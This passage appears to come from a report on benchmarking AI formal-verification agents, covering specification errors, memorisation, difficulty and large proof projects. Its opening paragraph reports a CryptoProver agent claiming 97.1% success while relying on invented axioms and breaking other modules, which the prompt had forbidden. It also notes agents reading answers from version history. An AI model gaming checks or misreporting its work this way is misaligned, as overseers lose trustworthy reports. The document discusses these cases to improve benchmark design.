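An earlier version of CryptoProver shows why the scoring must cover the whole project. The agent reported success on 97.1% of the proof obligations, but an audit found 11 proofs that relied on axioms the agent had invented and five that broke proofs in other modules. The prompt had forbidden both. The current version re-verifies affected modules and automatically rejects new axioms.

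### Corrections, fresh tasks and difficulty

Every large audit so far has found faulty specifications, so a benchmark needs a way for solvers to report them. Vero accepts a formal proof that a task is wrong. Developers could test this reporting process by planting known errors in a private copy and counting how many the solvers report. They should also number each release, since a correction can change the scores.

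The usual test for memorisation is to compare a model's results on tasks of similar difficulty that appeared before and after its training ended. Agents can also find existing answers while they are being evaluated. CryptoProver was given a project with its proofs removed, but the original proofs remained in the version history, so the system rejects any round in which the agent reads source code from that history.

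A reasonable test of difficulty is whether the best current system, with a stated budget, leaves at least a quarter of the tasks unsolved. Each unsolved task also needs a known solution, because otherwise it may be impossible. AutoSpec met the first condition in November 2026. With up to 100 tool calls per task, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0%, including 89.2% of the 93 smaller programs and 50.0% of the 66 larger ones. GPT-6 Sol proved 18.9%. But Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, proved only 3.8%, so another year of similar progress would exhaust the benchmark. Developers need to include some tasks that are far too hard for today's systems.

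### Trade-offs, and the case for small benchmarks

If a system scores 50%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points on AutoSpec's 159 tasks and about 1 on the 10,868 usable vericoding tasks. But if a quarter of the vericoding successes are on specifications that differ from the intended ones, as Bursuc and colleagues' sample suggested, about 12 of the 50 points are doubtful. The smaller benchmark is then more informative, provided its specifications are right.

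Small benchmarks are also easier to correct, and Sosso and colleagues were able to audit all of CLEVER. A compromise is a large benchmark with a random subset that experts examine closely. CLEVER's team spent 40 minutes on each specification, and at that rate a subset of 300 tasks would take 200 hours. Scores on this subset could help correct scores on the rest.

Deriving specifications automatically avoids some of the labour of writing them by hand. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes Rocq source code and generates the theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. The tool could produce tasks from any published Rocq code, but the tasks would all be translations, and errors in the original code would carry over.

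Translation tools limit how realistic a benchmark can be. Li and Wang removed object-oriented structure from their programs where Aeneas could not handle it. Ho and colleagues' version of Aeneas still does not support concurrency or raw pointers, so an engineer has to manually model any function that uses them. A benchmark that leaves out such functions is easier to build and trust, but its results apply less well to ordinary systems code.

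The best reference specification depends on the subject. Cryptographic algorithms have official standards. Ho and colleagues translated these into Lean, line by line where possible, so that reviewers could compare the two side by side, and ran the official test cases on the result. Python has no comparable standard. Andrews and Zhang point out in *Formalizing CPython* (2026) that in practice "Python" means whatever the main interpreter, CPython, does. Most bug reports have neither a standard nor a reliable program that could serve as the reference. For those, developers could approve several references and accept an answer that matches any of them, but somebody would have to think of the alternatives in advance.

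### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

Some recent verification projects are much larger than any benchmark task. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs.

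According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the teams turned existing tests for 239 entry points into specifications. Each requires roughly this:

```
for every input smaller than 64 MB,
the program exits normally, with no crash,
memory-safety error or failed assertion
```

The work took a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Keles puts the total at a billion lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML parser libexpat, and prepared fixes for them.

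The proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. They cover only the chosen entry points and leave out dynamic linking and hardware faults. They also do little to establish that the output is right. A decompression library that returned the wrong bytes for every file would pass unless the original test contained an assertion about the output. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

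This project aimed to verify software, so it is not a benchmark that compares AI systems under fixed rules. Claude also changed some of the programs to repair their bugs. The 239 entry points include only successes, so they don't give a success rate. However, Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. These could become difficult benchmark tasks once someone establishes which are true.

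Judging by the project, a benchmark could contain hundreds of complete programs, with specifications taken from existing tests. The programs would be varied, but the property to prove would be nearly the same for all of them. By November 2026, agents in Andrews and Zhang's work had copied 4,071 CPython functions into Lean, tested them against real Python and proved theorems about them, and a second agent had accepted each one. The properties there are more varied, but all the functions belong to one interpreter.

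Working on compiled code also avoids needing a separate translator for each programming language. This approach is no longer limited to RISC-V. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) announced an end-to-end proof about an x86 program on Linux. Keles objects that the models of the processor and operating system are still large, and that an error in either could invalidate the proofs.

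### Specification as the new bottleneck

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that once AI automates proof, the main challenge will be specifying the properties people care about. He still expected this to be much easier than writing proofs by hand. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, make a similar argument using a queue shared by several threads. Before proving the queue correct, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, which operations happen in a single step, and whether the program can run out of memory.

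They also describe how a model can make a false claim provable. An AI system translated into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5, or 45), but it declared `x` to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is trivially true because its assumption never holds.

Experience with large projects supports part of the argument. When Ho and colleagues started, they needed about six months to verify one component of an encryption algorithm. An agent now formalises, implements and verifies a whole additional algorithm in about a week, and people then review the work for a few days. They concentrate on the standards and the main theorems, because Lean checks the rest. For Signal's main code library, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.5 million lines of generated proof that rest on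 about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor definitions. The trusted text is only about 0.4% as long as the proof, although 26,000 lines is still a lot to review.

Proof remains the main difficulty for some programs. AutoSpec supplies every specification, yet Claude Opus 5.5 proved only 17 of the benchmark's 34 graph programs. In the proofs the model completed, the largest tenth of the theorems contained nearly half of the proof steps, and most of these large theorems concerned loops, recursion and invariants. A benchmark can separate the difficulty of proof from that of writing specifications by running each task twice, once with the reference specification and once with only the description.
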